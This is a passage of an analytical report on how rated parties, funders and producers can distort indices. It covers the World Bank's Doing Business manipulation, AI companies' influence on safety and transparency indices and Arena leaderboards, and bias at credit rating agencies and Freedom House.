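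People on short-term consulting contracts were the most afraid, because the Bank could decline to renew their contracts and some would then have risked losing the right to stay in the United States. Permanent staff were afraid too, and some remained so more than a year after Djankov left. Team members took their concerns about the data to the department's management only after his departure, which Romer dates to April 2020. Devex's *The World Bank’s Doing Business scandal* reports that he left after labelling his critics "marxists".

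### Selling advice to the countries it scored

The Bank also sold consulting to middle- and high-income countries as Reimbursable Advisory Services. Some of these contracts were meant to improve the conditions that Doing Business measured, so the Bank was paid to help countries raise scores that it also set. Alfaro and colleagues called this an "apparent conflict of interest".

Saudi Arabia was a significant customer of the Bank. Its officials were unhappy that the 2019 edition had left out many reforms they considered successful, and Bank employees then worked hard to build Doing Business into the country's contracts. In January 2019 Djankov gave a speech in Saudi Arabia predicting that the Bank's advice would bring large gains in the index. First place among the improvers would have confirmed his forecast and shown the Saudi government that its money had been well spent. Djankov and other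 officials were also talking to the government about hosting a revived Reformers Club, which honoured countries for business-friendly changes. Machen and colleagues list these as possible motives but did not establish that anybody traded a contract for a rank.

Advice also created less obvious pressure. Members of the Doing Business team said colleagues from the advisory side lobbied them to recognise reforms in the countries those colleagues advised. Doing Business employees also gave such advice themselves until the department ended the practice. The Bank barred them from scoring countries on the indicators they had advised on, but several said conflicts of interest were impossible to avoid.

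In China's case, the Bank publicly cited its own rankings as evidence that its advice worked. After the 2018 edition, the Bank's leaders worked with Chinese officials on advisory projects meant to improve the country's results. The World Bank (2020) later credited its technical assistance for China's rise from 78th in the 2018 edition to 31st in the 2020 edition. The reviews list no altered Chinese data for 2020, so the 2020 rank may be sound, but the 2018 rank had been altered. The corrected 2018 rank was 85th, which means China had climbed 54 places instead of 47. The alteration therefore hid a fall in the 2018 edition and understated the rise that followed.

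### What the accused officials replied

Georgieva had become managing director of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in October 2019, so the findings put her job at risk. She rejected them the day they came out. The next day she told IMF staff that the accusation was "not true" and that she had never pressed anyone to manipulate data, according to a transcript quoted by Asia Financial.

Georgieva gave a fuller defence in a letter to the IMF board's ethics committee, described in Bloomberg's *Georgieva Gives IMF Board Detailed Defense on World Bank Probe* (2021). She wrote that she had asked the team to check every data point thoroughly and to deal with complaints from many countries that their reforms had not raised their ranks. She said she learned only later that the team had decided to change China's data. She added that China's rank had not risen, which is true, but it would have fallen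 seven places without the changes. In a further statement, reported in Reuters' *IMF chief Georgieva says she was misled by law firm* (2021), she denied any link between the ranking and the capital increase and said she had been told that she was not a subject of the investigation.

Devarajan supported Georgieva. He said that he had never felt pressure to change China's scores, and that she had told him to make sure China got credit for its reforms "without compromising the integrity of Doing Business". In remarks reported by Rappler, he complained that the lawyers had left out that last phrase and used only half of what he told them. He described some of the changes as corrections of coding errors and others as judgement calls. His email of 19 October fits his claim that nobody pressed him, since he evidently felt free to recommend publishing the unwelcome rank. But he made that recommendation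 after the team had tried several alternatives and found none satisfactory, and the Bank did not follow it.

Joseph Stiglitz, a former chief economist of the Bank, called the investigation "a hatchet job" and said Doing Business staff had told him they felt no pressure from Georgieva in 2017. But most of the people the internal auditors interviewed reported pressure from Bank management, though the audit does not name Georgieva.

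Sandefur considers two possible defences of Georgieva. He rejects the first, that the changes were innocent judgement calls, because three separate reviews contradict it. The second is that nobody claims to have heard her order any manipulation. He accepts this but argues that it does not clear her. By the investigators' account, she had the team test one method after another for its effect on a single country's rank, and approved the report only once the rank had improved. A manager who does that does not need to tell anyone to falsify a figure. The argument is persuasive if the investigators have the sequence of events right, and the emails support much of that sequence. Her motive is less certain, because the evidence for it is largely the timing of the capital talks and Devarajan's understanding of one remark.

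Djankov denied having any role in revising the 2018 edition and said he had been in London for most of the relevant period, but building records showed he was in the Bank's Washington offices shortly before publication. He said he did not remember his email approving the changes and could not explain it. On the 2020 edition, he said two senior officials in the Bank's Middle East department had suggested displacing Jordan, which both denied. He said one of his managers had decided to leave out Azerbaijan's reforms, but he also defended the decision as correct. Several employees said the instruction came from him, and the investigators did not believe his account.

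The investigators found no sign that the president's office or the board took part in the 2020 alterations. David Malpass had replaced Kim as president by then, and Sandefur doubts that the investigators looked hard enough. They gave the Saudi case less than a page of narrative, never mentioned Malpass by name, and did not say whether they had interviewed him or searched his emails. Sandefur also cites a Bloomberg report that Malpass had considered changes to the method that would have lowered China's rank. If so, the index faced political interest in both raising and lowering ranks within about two years.

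The IMF's executive board examined the accusations against Georgieva over eight meetings and questioned both her and the lawyers twice (MercoPress, 2021). On 11 October 2021 it decided to keep her, expressing "full confidence" in her and finding that its review "did not conclusively demonstrate" an improper role (Kurtenbach, 2021). Janet Yellen, Treasury Secretary of the United States, the IMF's largest shareholder, called the issues serious but saw no basis for a change of leadership without further direct evidence (U.S. Treasury, 2021). The board was deciding whether the evidence was strong enough to remove Georgieva, not whether staff had altered the data, and its decision left the Bank's corrections in place.

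### How the index ended

The alterations came to light because team members reported them. In early 2020, staff anonymously raised concerns about the integrity of the data in a Bank-wide survey. In April, the acting chief economist wrote to the team to support its work and asked it to report any pressure, past or present. Eight employees came forward in June. By then, China's false rank had gone uncorrected for more than two and a half years.

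On 27 August 2020, the World Bank announced in its *Doing Business Data Irregularities Statement* that it was pausing publication and reviewing the last five editions. In December, its internal auditors reported that nine of the 15 team members they interviewed said they had felt direct or indirect pressure to manipulate data. Eight of those nine, the same employees who had come forward in June, said they had done so. The auditors rated the working environment "critical", the most severe level, and rated the weaknesses in software and procedure less severe.

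On 16 December, the World Bank (2020) published the audit and the corrected data and said it was still preparing the 2021 edition. The following April, it set out many of the missing rules in a manual. But it had not said publicly who had asked for the altered ranks, or why. Alfaro and colleagues, who delivered their own review on 1 September 2021, objected that without this information nobody could judge whether the new rules would be enough.

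On 16 September 2021, the Bank's board released the WilmerHale report. The same day, the World Bank (2021) announced that it was discontinuing Doing Business after 17 editions and promised to develop a new way of assessing the business climate. It keeps the old site as an archive, where readers can download the full historical data with the figures for the four countries corrected.

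## How can AI companies influence the indices that rate them?

AI companies can influence an index by refusing to give it information, by arguing with its producer over questions and draft scores, and by tailoring what they publish to the scoring rules. They can also game the benchmarks an index relies on, restrict what outside testers publish, or take legal action that involves the organisations rating them. Much of this is ordinary, and some of it makes the index more accurate. None of the cases below shows an AI index changing a score under improper pressure. This is only weak reassurance, because the World Bank's altered Doing Business scores stood for more than two years before staff came forward.

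### Declining to take part

A company can decline to answer an index's survey. The Future of Life Institute still grades companies that don't respond, using public evidence. In July 2026 the five companies that answered took the top five places, with an average score of 1.83. Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer and took the bottom four, with an average of 0.58. The missing answers probably explain only part of that gap, since three of those four have not published a full safety framework either.

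Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, sees the response rate as a good sign. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, he said that companies at first showed little or no interest in the survey and that more than half now answer it. But the share has recently fallen, from five of eight companies in December 2025 to five of nine now.

The FMTI, by contrast, leaves out some companies that don't take part. For the 2025 edition, the team approached 23 companies, scored the seven that wrote reports and six others it considered important, and left out the remaining ten. Wan and colleagues name nine of the ten. Stability AI and Zhipu AI never replied, while 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia declined. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third said this kind of transparency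 did not suit a company that sells to businesses, although the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses.

A company that refuses to take part in the FMTI can avoid a score, unless the FMTI team thinks it too important to omit. Microsoft, Apple and xAI all wrote no report, but only xAI received a 2025 score, of 14. Leaving companies out probably raises the industry's average. The six companies that the team scored from public sources averaged 25. If the ten missing companies had also averaged 25, the overall average would have been about 34 instead of 40.7.

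Companies' secrecy also affects which questions index producers ask. The Future of Life Institute does not grade companies' spending on protecting their model weights (the files that make up a trained model) from theft, because companies rarely publish this information. The FMTI team did ask about protective measures, and eight of the 13 companies described theirs well enough to earn the point, some for the first time.

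Companies sometimes have good reasons for withholding information. Google told the FMTI team that exact figures for computing power could help competitors work out its methods and attackers reverse-engineer its models. Outsiders can rarely judge how strong such a reason is, and the company scores zero on that indicator either way.

### Arguing over the questions

Companies that take part can help shape the rules. Two of the changes that made FMTI points easier to earn in 2025, on training data sources and on figures that only a supplier holds, came partly from conversations with companies. Both changes are sensible, because companies had been disclosing nothing on some of the old questions, and a developer cannot publish a figure that its cloud provider never gave it. But these companies also want questions they can easily answer, and Wan and colleagues do not say which companies asked for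 what.

Mistral, which came last in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, told Axios that the institute's approach penalises open models, which businesses can adapt and fit with their own safety controls. The complaint has some force, because one indicator measures whether a company stops people from using further training to remove a model's safeguards, which is very hard once anyone can download the model. But Mistral also got Fs for its safety framework and governance, and a company can publish a safety framework whether or not its models are open. Open developers also don't do badly in every index. They averaged 50 points in the 2025 FMTI, against 35 for developers of closed models.

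### Correcting a draft score

The FMTI's response phase gives companies a recognised way to change their scores. In 2025 the team sent each of the 13 companies a draft report with a score and a written justification for every indicator. Companies had a week to reply, and many followed up with long email exchanges and online meetings. On average, a company corrected, clarified or added to its disclosures on 18.9 indicators and gained 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained the most, rising from 47 to 66. Most of the score changes followed from what companies told the team, though a few came from the team applying its criteria more consistently. The average draft score was about 31, so nearly a quarter of the final average came from this phase.

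Many of these gains probably corrected mistakes. When the team does its own research on a company, its most common error is missing something the company has published. Wan and colleagues tested this on six companies by having an AI agent search for the same evidence. On average, the agent found more relevant information than the human researchers on 13 of the 100 indicators per company, and less on eight. A company knows where its own documents are, so it can fill such gaps quickly. It can also disclose something new during the response phase, which the team then publishes, so the extra point reflects a real gain in transparency.

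The people checking the draft all want a higher score, so they have little reason to report errors in their favour. Suppose a company deserves 50 points, but the draft misses ten of them and wrongly awards four others, for a total of 44. The company points out only the ten missing points, so its final score is 54, which is closer to the truth than the draft but too high. An equally open company that never replies stays at 44. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the effort companies put in considerably affects their scores.

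Long private exchanges can also let a company wear scorers down, or make them reluctant to offend someone whose help they will need next year. Wan and colleagues say the contact built trust, and they sent companies the release materials a few days early as a courtesy. Nothing in their account suggests that they awarded undeserved points. They also publish the final report on each company, so rivals and journalists can check whether a disclosure deserves its point.

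The Future of Life Institute describes no phase in its method for companies to respond to draft grades. Companies can make their case only through the survey and their public documents, before staff send the evidence to the reviewers for grading. This shields reviewers from lobbying over draft grades, but it also leaves companies no formal chance to correct factual mistakes before publication.

### Writing to the test

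Companies that wrote their own FMTI reports in 2025 scored about twice as high as the others, partly because they could disclose things that outsiders could not find. The FMTI team also gave them more guidance than before by including example answers in its reporting template for the first time. Almost all of IBM's answers follow the format of those examples, and IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history.

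Copying the format is not cheating, because the FMTI measures disclosure, and a company that publishes information purely to raise its score still becomes more transparent. IBM used the format to publish information that most developers keep secret, including an estimate that its model cost $10 million to build, including $4 million for processing data. Writer was the only other company to disclose its costs.

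The system works less well when a carefully worded answer earns as much as an informative one. Writer earned all five points for usage data, which covers how much people use a model and for what, although it says it lacks important information about how its customers use its models. Wan and colleagues also found that no company publishes detailed figures on how much people use its flagship model. They call Anthropic a leader on usage data because it published findings from a million conversations, but it earned only three of the five points. Developers get credit for naming whoever holds the missing information, which probably explains part of the difference.

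Safety indices are more exposed to this problem than transparency indices, because they often use documents as evidence of conduct. A company can improve a written policy far more easily than it can change how managers treat someone who raises a concern. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but said that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which bars someone from criticising the company. An index that scored only the written policy would have missed this. The institute has a separate indicator for each company's whistleblowing record, based on outside evidence and past incidents.

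### Publishing the best of 27 models

A company can also influence an index through the benchmarks that the index's producer uses. The Future of Life Institute chooses which companies to grade partly by their rankings on Arena, a website that scores AI models based on users' votes. Users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about two million of these contests and found that Arena let developers test several versions of a model privately, then publish a score only for the version they chose to release. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and the paper discloses this.

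Picking the best of several scores raises the published score even if every version is equally good. A score from a limited number of votes is partly luck, and the highest of several scores probably had good luck. If the errors follow a normal distribution:

expected best score = true score + c × s

Here s is the standard error, the typical size of the random error in one score, and c depends on the number of versions tested. It is about 0.6 for two versions, 1.5 for ten and 2.0 for 27. Arena's margins of error for the models in the researchers' first experiment were about ±21 points. If those are the usual 95% margins, s is about 11. A company that submitted 27 identical models and published the best score would then gain about 21 points on average without improving its model.

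Singh and colleagues tried this on Arena with two models from Cohere's Aya family. They submitted one model twice under different names, and then submitted two versions of a larger model.

| Submission | Lower score | Higher score | Models ranked in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B | 1052 | 1069 | 4 |
| Two versions of Aya-Vision-32B | 1059 | 1097 | 9 |

Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the 17-point gap is ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but a company that can choose which score to publish benefits from this noise. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, thought Arena's first, shorter response skipped the most interesting issue, which was that vendors could test dozens of models and publish only the best score.

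Arena addressed the issue in its longer response, arguing that the advantage fades because users keep voting after a model's release, and the new votes are not selected for luck. For a model released with 2,000 test votes, about half of the lucky gain remains after 2,000 new votes, and a tenth remains after 18,000. Arena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which fits the formula above with a standard error of about 5. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 new votes.

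The evidence favours Arena on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' larger estimates come from a simulation, and Arena objects that they chose the simulation's spread of scores arbitrarily. Their paper also reports the simulation's results inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. But even a small, temporary gain matters when models are close together. Four models, for example, ranked between two identical copies of another model.

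The two sides also disagree about who could use private testing. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and concluded that only certain developers knew they could test privately. Arena says that its policy has been public since March 2024, that any developer may test as many versions as capacity allows, and that Cohere itself had tested nine, including models that process images.

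Arena's rankings can be manipulated in other ways. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) cites research in which a few hundred fake votes among 1.7 million significantly changed the top rankings. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) describes three tactics: voting strategically, submitting questions that suit one's own model, and entering extra models to improve its position. Each tactic could raise a model by up to 15 to 20 places, and all three together by up to 45. These figures come from experiments on public leaderboard data and are not evidence that any developer has manipulated the rankings.

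Gaming Arena probably has little effect on the Future of Life Institute's index. A high Arena ranking helps a company get into the index but does not raise its safety grade, so a company that gamed Arena would mostly end up being graded in an index it might prefer to avoid. The institute also does not follow the ranking mechanically. It looked at past rankings as well as those of 11 April 2026, and it kept DeepSeek for one more edition although the company had no model in the top ten. Including DeepSeek lowered the average from 1.38 to 1.27.

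The institute uses results from four safety benchmarks directly in its grades for current harms. If a benchmark's questions are public, a developer can test many versions of a model on them and release the one that scores best. The institute says benchmark results should be treated as a floor, not a comprehensive picture of harm.

### When testers depend on access

Outside organisations cannot test unreleased models or see internal data unless the company agrees. This gives companies influence over the testers, and indirectly over safety indices, since the Future of Life Institute credits companies for independent testing and review.

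METR, the nonprofit that estimates models' time horizons, spent part of 2026 assessing how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The stated purpose of the redactions was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely share its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether any finding depended heavily on them.

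Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since detailed evidence of how a company speeds up its research could help competitors do the same. But readers then have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence they cannot see, which is harder because, according to METR, much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Access to non-public data has not stopped METR from criticising Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but said those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) said that the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey that provided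 little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic still gave METR extensive non-public data later that year.

The subtler effects show up in METR's account of an earlier project that involved several companies. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the organisation says that its need for good working relationships with companies affected both the design of the project and its judgement calls:

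- It offered companies a "silent exit option", which, as the name suggests, let them leave without publicity.
- It challenged only the redactions that passed a fairly high bar.
- It left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main findings.
- It tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety.

METR also sent companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response. It told them it was not asking for approval, and it stands by its conclusions.

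Each of these choices is defensible, and METR deserves credit for disclosing them. But the purpose of an index is to compare companies, and METR felt it had to avoid comparisons to keep the companies' cooperation. The Future of Life Institute and the FMTI team can publish rankings more easily because they can score a company from public evidence if it refuses to help. However, they see much less of what happens inside the company.

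### Subpoenas to nonprofits

In 2025 OpenAI served subpoenas, legal demands for documents or testimony, on several nonprofits that had criticised it or campaigned to regulate it. The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* reported that at least seven said they had received one. They included the Future of Life Institute and Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. Encode's president, Sneha Revanur, is one of the seven reviewers who graded OpenAI for the institute's July 2026 index.

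The subpoenas arose from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk tried to stop OpenAI from changing its corporate structure. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told critics that the company was preserving evidence for that case and looking for conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. According to The Decoder, Kwon also said that Encode had sided with Musk early in the dispute and that OpenAI was not suing Encode. Ann O'Leary, an attorney for OpenAI, later told The Decoder that OpenAI wanted to know who funded these groups and whether their backers owned stakes in its competitors.

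Some of the recipients saw the subpoenas as intimidation. *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, received two in August 2025, one addressed to Encode and one to Calvin personally. Calvin thought the Musk case was a pretext and, in a statement quoted in *OpenAI #15* (thezvi), described the episode as the most stressful period of their professional life. The founder of another recipient, The Midas Project, said that OpenAI had demanded all of the group's communications with journalists and lawmakers. That demand goes well beyond funding, although OpenAI could argue that such messages might reveal coordination with a competitor.

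Whatever OpenAI intended, a small organisation has to spend time and money answering a subpoena, and the subpoena may make others more cautious about criticising a company that can afford many lawyers.

The Future of Life Institute kept publishing its index, and the grades show no obvious effect from the subpoenas. OpenAI came second in both December 2025 and July 2026, with almost the same score, and it answered the July survey. The available accounts tie the subpoenas to the Musk case and to campaigning, not to the index. Still, a legal dispute could make a reviewer wary of giving a harsh grade, or leave them with a grievance. The institute says it chose reviewers with no conflicts of interest. Because it keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders cannot compare Revanur's grades for OpenAI with those of the other reviewers.

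## Does it matter who funds and runs an index?

It does, although the clearest evidence comes from outside AI. One credit rating agency gave higher ratings after it began charging the companies it rated. Freedom House, which scores countries on political freedom, has long received most of its money from the US government, and it gave countries friendly to the US better scores than other indices did, especially during the Cold War. In AI, the Future of Life Institute campaigns for laws to regulate the companies it grades, and the FMTI belongs to a Stanford centre that has partnerships with two of the companies the index scores. Nobody has shown that the campaigning or the partnerships changed a score.

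People with an interest in an index's results can shape them without altering any scores, because the producer makes many choices before scoring begins. If rated companies pay, they can choose the rater with the easiest criteria, which gives every rater a reason to relax its own. They can also decline to buy a rating they expect to be bad, so the weakest companies may never appear. An outside funder with an agenda can pay for reports on the countries or topics it cares about and stop paying when the findings become unwelcome. A producer that campaigns on its subject will tend to choose indicators that reflect its concerns, invite reviewers who share them, and publish when lawmakers are paying attention. These influences can be present even if everyone involved is sincere, and an audit that recalculates every score won't detect them.

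### When the rated party pays

Credit rating agencies grade bonds, which are loans that companies and governments sell to investors, by how likely the borrower is to repay. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) once charged investors. Moody's began charging the borrowers, or issuers, in 1970, and S&P did the same in July 1974. This arrangement is called issuer-pays.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used the four-year gap to test whether the change of payer affected the ratings. It compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

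| Period | Who paid Moody's | Who paid S&P | S&P's ratings compared with Moody's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 to mid-1974 | Issuers | Investors | Lower |
| Mid-1974 to 1978 | Issuers | Issuers | No different |

Because both agencies rated the same bonds, a change in the economy or in companies' finances cannot explain why the gap closed. S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. That cut the interest rate that issuers paid by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved a typical issuer $51,000 a year, or over $222,000 in 2010 money. (These figures imply a typical bond issue of about $51 million.)

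According to the published version of the study (2012), S&P's ratings rose from 1974 only for bonds with higher expected fees, where S&P had the most to earn, or lower credit quality, where the issuer had the most to gain. If S&P had simply been correcting earlier ratings that were too harsh, its ratings of other bonds would have risen too. The study cannot show which ratings were more accurate, because it compares S&P's ratings with Moody's and not with later defaults.

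The change in who paid for S&P's ratings made them harder to compare over time, as a change in method would have. Companies would have seemed to become safer borrowers after 1974 even if none had and S&P's written criteria had stayed the same.

The conflict grew sharper with mortgage-backed securities, which banks made by bundling thousands of home loans. Banks needed top ratings to sell them and could choose among agencies, a practice known as rating shopping. *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (Lucas, 2023) accepts that there is "ample evidence" that this led agencies to rate debt higher than its risk justified. Moody's employees testified to Congress after the 2008 financial crisis that the company had encouraged them to focus on revenue and market share once its shares began trading publicly. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage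 securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

*Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020), from the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that credit ratings give a stronger and less biased signal when issuers pay for them than when investors pay or governments sponsor them. Its main evidence is that bonds with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years, even among mortgage products during the financial crisis.

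That is true, but it answers only part of the complaint, because ratings can put bonds in the right order and still badly understate their risk. Suppose investors expected far fewer defaults, but 10% of the bonds in the top category default and 20% of those in the next. An AI index could fail in the same way, with a sound ranking but grades that are all too generous.

Lucas argues that ending the issuer-pays model would not be enough to make ratings accurate, because other payers have interests too. An investor who owns a bond loses money when an agency downgrades it, while one thinking of buying would like a lower rating, which would lower the price.

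Neither the Future of Life Institute nor the FMTI team describes charging companies for a score. AI developers do hire outside testers, which is closer to the issuer-pays model, where the rated company pays the rater. In its survey, the institute now asks about those testers' ties to the companies. The World Bank had a similar arrangement when it sold advice to governments that it also ranked.

### When a funder has an agenda

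Freedom House's annual report, *Freedom in the World*, has scored countries since the early 1970s. It now gives 195 countries and 13 territories up to four points on each of 25 indicators, such as whether elections are fair and whether the press is free. The US government funds Freedom House and also uses its scores, for example to help decide which countries qualify for aid from the Millennium Challenge Corporation, which has given out more than $10 billion since 2004. Critics have therefore long suspected that Freedom House favours American allies.

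In *Testing for a Political Bias in Freedom House Democracy Scores*, Steiner (2011) compared Freedom House's ratings with those of other democracy indices and tested whether a country's ties to the United States predicted the difference. If Freedom House were merely imprecise, its errors should not favor US allies over rivals. For the years before 1989, closer ties consistently predicted better ratings, and Steiner calls the bias substantial. For later years the estimates are less consistent and point to a smaller bias.

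Other researchers also find a bias, but disagree about its size. *The Politics of Rating Freedom* (Bush, 2017) combined statistical analysis with interviews and Freedom House's internal archive. It found that countries aligned with US foreign policy tended to get better scores from Freedom House than from Polity, a 21-point scale of democracy that academics often use. *Искажение рейтингов Freedom House в зависимости от американского отношения к странам* (Royce, 2025) also used Polity, and estimated how friendly the United States was to each country from arms transfers and votes at the United Nations. It found that American friendliness affected a country's Freedom House score about half as much as its system of government did, and that the two effects have become nearly equal in recent years.

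Steiner's estimates show the bias shrinking after the Cold War, while Royce's show it growing. One possible reason is that democracies tend to vote with the United States and buy its weapons. If Polity misses some of what makes a country free, friendliness to the United States will partly reflect the freedom Polity misses and look like bias. Royce's article appeared in a journal in Russia, whose government banned Freedom House as an "undesirable" organisation in 2024. That is no reason to dismiss the calculation, but people who study raters can have interests too.

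All of these tests show that Freedom House differs from other indices in a pattern that suits the United States, but this is evidence of bias only if the other indices are right. The gap could also come from an honest disagreement over what democracy means.

Bush's article *Should we trust democracy ratings?* describes how this bias could arise without any instruction from Washington. In the 1970s the social scientist Raymond Gastil produced the ratings almost alone, with uncredited help from his wife, Jeanette. He later described his method as "hunches and intuitions". He based the ratings on the rights traditional in Western democracies, which emphasised limited government and individual liberties, values that American foreign policy also claimed to defend. A team took over in 1990, around the time Steiner's estimate of the bias drops. The Cold War was ending at the same time, so it is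 hard to separate the effects of the new process from those of the new politics.

Individual criteria can also favour particular kinds of country. Freedom House (2025) explains that it used to have an indicator that gave points to traditional monarchies that had no political parties or significant elections but consulted the public in some way. Several Gulf monarchies, which are close American partners, seem to fit that description. Freedom House has since dropped the indicator and covers such consultation elsewhere in its method. Nothing suggests that it created the indicator to help allies, but a country could still have benefited from it.

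Freedom House rejects the charge of bias. According to its *FAQ*, it derives its indicators from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, vets its analysts for political bias, and asks them to tie any change in a score to real events. Analysts then defend their scores before outside advisers and staff, who compare the scores with those for other countries and earlier years. These checks should catch an analyst who favours a particular government, but they are much less likely to catch an assumption that the analysts, advisers and staff all share.

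Freedom House's critics disagree about which way it leans. *Freedom House Turns Partisan*, published by the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, complains that one Freedom House report presented the positions of the Democratic party and the left as objective analysis. Its examples include immigration levels, campaign finance and labour law, which it regards as ordinary policy choices unrelated to universal rights. This too is an argument about criteria, and recalculating the scores would not settle it.

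Bush argues that people are more likely to accept ratings from those who share their ideas about what to measure, whereas earlier research on trust in ratings had emphasised the rater's expertise and independence. Governments that depend on American aid cannot ignore the ratings, even if they disagree with them. Popularity among like-minded readers is therefore weak evidence that an index is neutral.

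A funder can also affect an index by withdrawing. In January 2025 the Trump administration froze most American foreign aid. Freedom House says it shortened many of the country reports in its 2025 and 2026 editions because of "ongoing budget constraints", but doesn't say what caused them. The number of analysts barely changed, from 132 to 134, but the number of expert advisers who review their scores fell from around 40 to 28, so each adviser now covers about seven countries or territories instead of five.

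Scores can drift when this happens, because people use the review meetings to check that a three in one country means the same as a three in another, or in the same country last year. So far there is no evidence of drift, but shorter reports leave readers with less material for checking a score.

### When the producer is a campaigner

The Future of Life Institute openly advocates AI regulation. Its press release for the December 2025 index, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, complaining that American AI companies are "less regulated than restaurants" and lobby against binding standards. In February 2026 the institute announced a multimillion-dollar national campaign for AI regulation, and in July it published the next edition of the index.

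Some of the index's indicators overlap with this work. One of the 37 records whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and another records whether it endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025. That statement, which the institute lists among its projects, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. An indicator on policy engagement also tracks companies' involvement in shaping AI safety laws, so a company may lose credit for opposing the kind of law the institute campaigns for.

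The Future of Life Institute groups the survey and the statement with other forms of "voluntary cooperation", such as signing the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It says the survey fills gaps in what companies publish, which is a fair reason to send one. The statement is harder to defend as a measure of information sharing, the domain that includes it, because a company could publish everything it knows about its models and still believe that a ban is bad policy.

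The effect on the grades depends on each reviewer's weights but is probably small. If reviewers weighted the ten information sharing indicators equally, each would count for one sixtieth of the overall score. Moving from an F to an A on one indicator would raise a company's overall score by 0.07, and on two by 0.13. That could still change a grade near a boundary, such as OpenAI's in July. Z.ai's chief executive endorsed the statement, but this does not seem to have helped the company, which got a D for information sharing, the same as Alibaba Cloud and xAI.

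The choice of domains matters more. The institute gives a sixth of the overall score to existential safety, its domain on plans for AI at or beyond human level. It acknowledges that the leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address such plans, but says it included the domain because prominent researchers consider this planning urgent. The industry also does worst in this domain.

Without the existential safety domain, Anthropic's overall grade would rise from a C+ to a B−, based on the published figures. Its overall score of 2.66 is the average of six domain scores, so those scores total about 15.96. Its D+ for existential safety represents a score between 1.3 and 1.7, which means the other five domains average between 2.85 and 2.93. OpenAI would rise from a C to a C+, Google DeepMind would stay at a C, and the order of the top four companies would not change.

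The domain is still a reasonable one for an AI safety index, because several of the companies say they are trying to build such systems. But a producer that cared most about jobs or the environment would have chosen other domains and given the same companies different grades for the same conduct. The institute says its current harms domain leaves out environmental costs, effects on education and the concentration of power.

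A campaigner for regulation also has something to gain from low grades, because they support the case for new laws. Under issuer-pays, by contrast, the rater gains by being generous. A constant bias in either direction would distort the level of the scores but leave the trend mostly intact, so a change in the producer's priorities is the greater danger to comparisons over time. The Superintelligence Statement was already an indicator in the December 2025 edition, published less than two months after the institute launched it. A company that had not endorsed the statement could therefore look worse than in the previous edition because of a test that did not exist then.

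The institute says it chose its seven reviewers for their expertise and their "absence of conflicts of interest", but its description of the method does not define a conflict. Several reviewers have strong public views on AI safety. In the December press release, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, warned about losing control of AI, after which "humanity's survival is no longer in our hands". Sneha Revanur runs an organisation that campaigns for AI regulation, and David Krueger initiated a well-known public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The institute could not have found a panel of experts without views, because a reviewer with no opinion on these questions would probably know little about them. It could have chosen a panel with a wider range of views, although the current one is not uniform. Robert Trager advises both governments and industry leaders, and Yi Zeng heads an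 AI safety institute in Beijing.

OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits raised the question of who funds the institute. Its largest gift by far came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, who donated cryptocurrency worth more than $600 million. Two other people connected with the institute have had stakes in companies it grades. Elon Musk, who gave it $10 million in 2015, later founded xAI. Jaan Tallinn, an institute co-founder, led an investment round in Anthropic in 2021.

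In July, Anthropic came first and xAI got an F, so only one of the two companies with ties to the institute did well. Anthropic also came first in SaferAI's separate scoring of company safety frameworks. Outside reviewers set the institute's grades, and the process it describes gives donors no role. Readers should still know that a co-founder of the institute invested in Anthropic, and that the institute's description of its method covers conflicts of interest only for the review panel.

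### What the FMTI team disclosed

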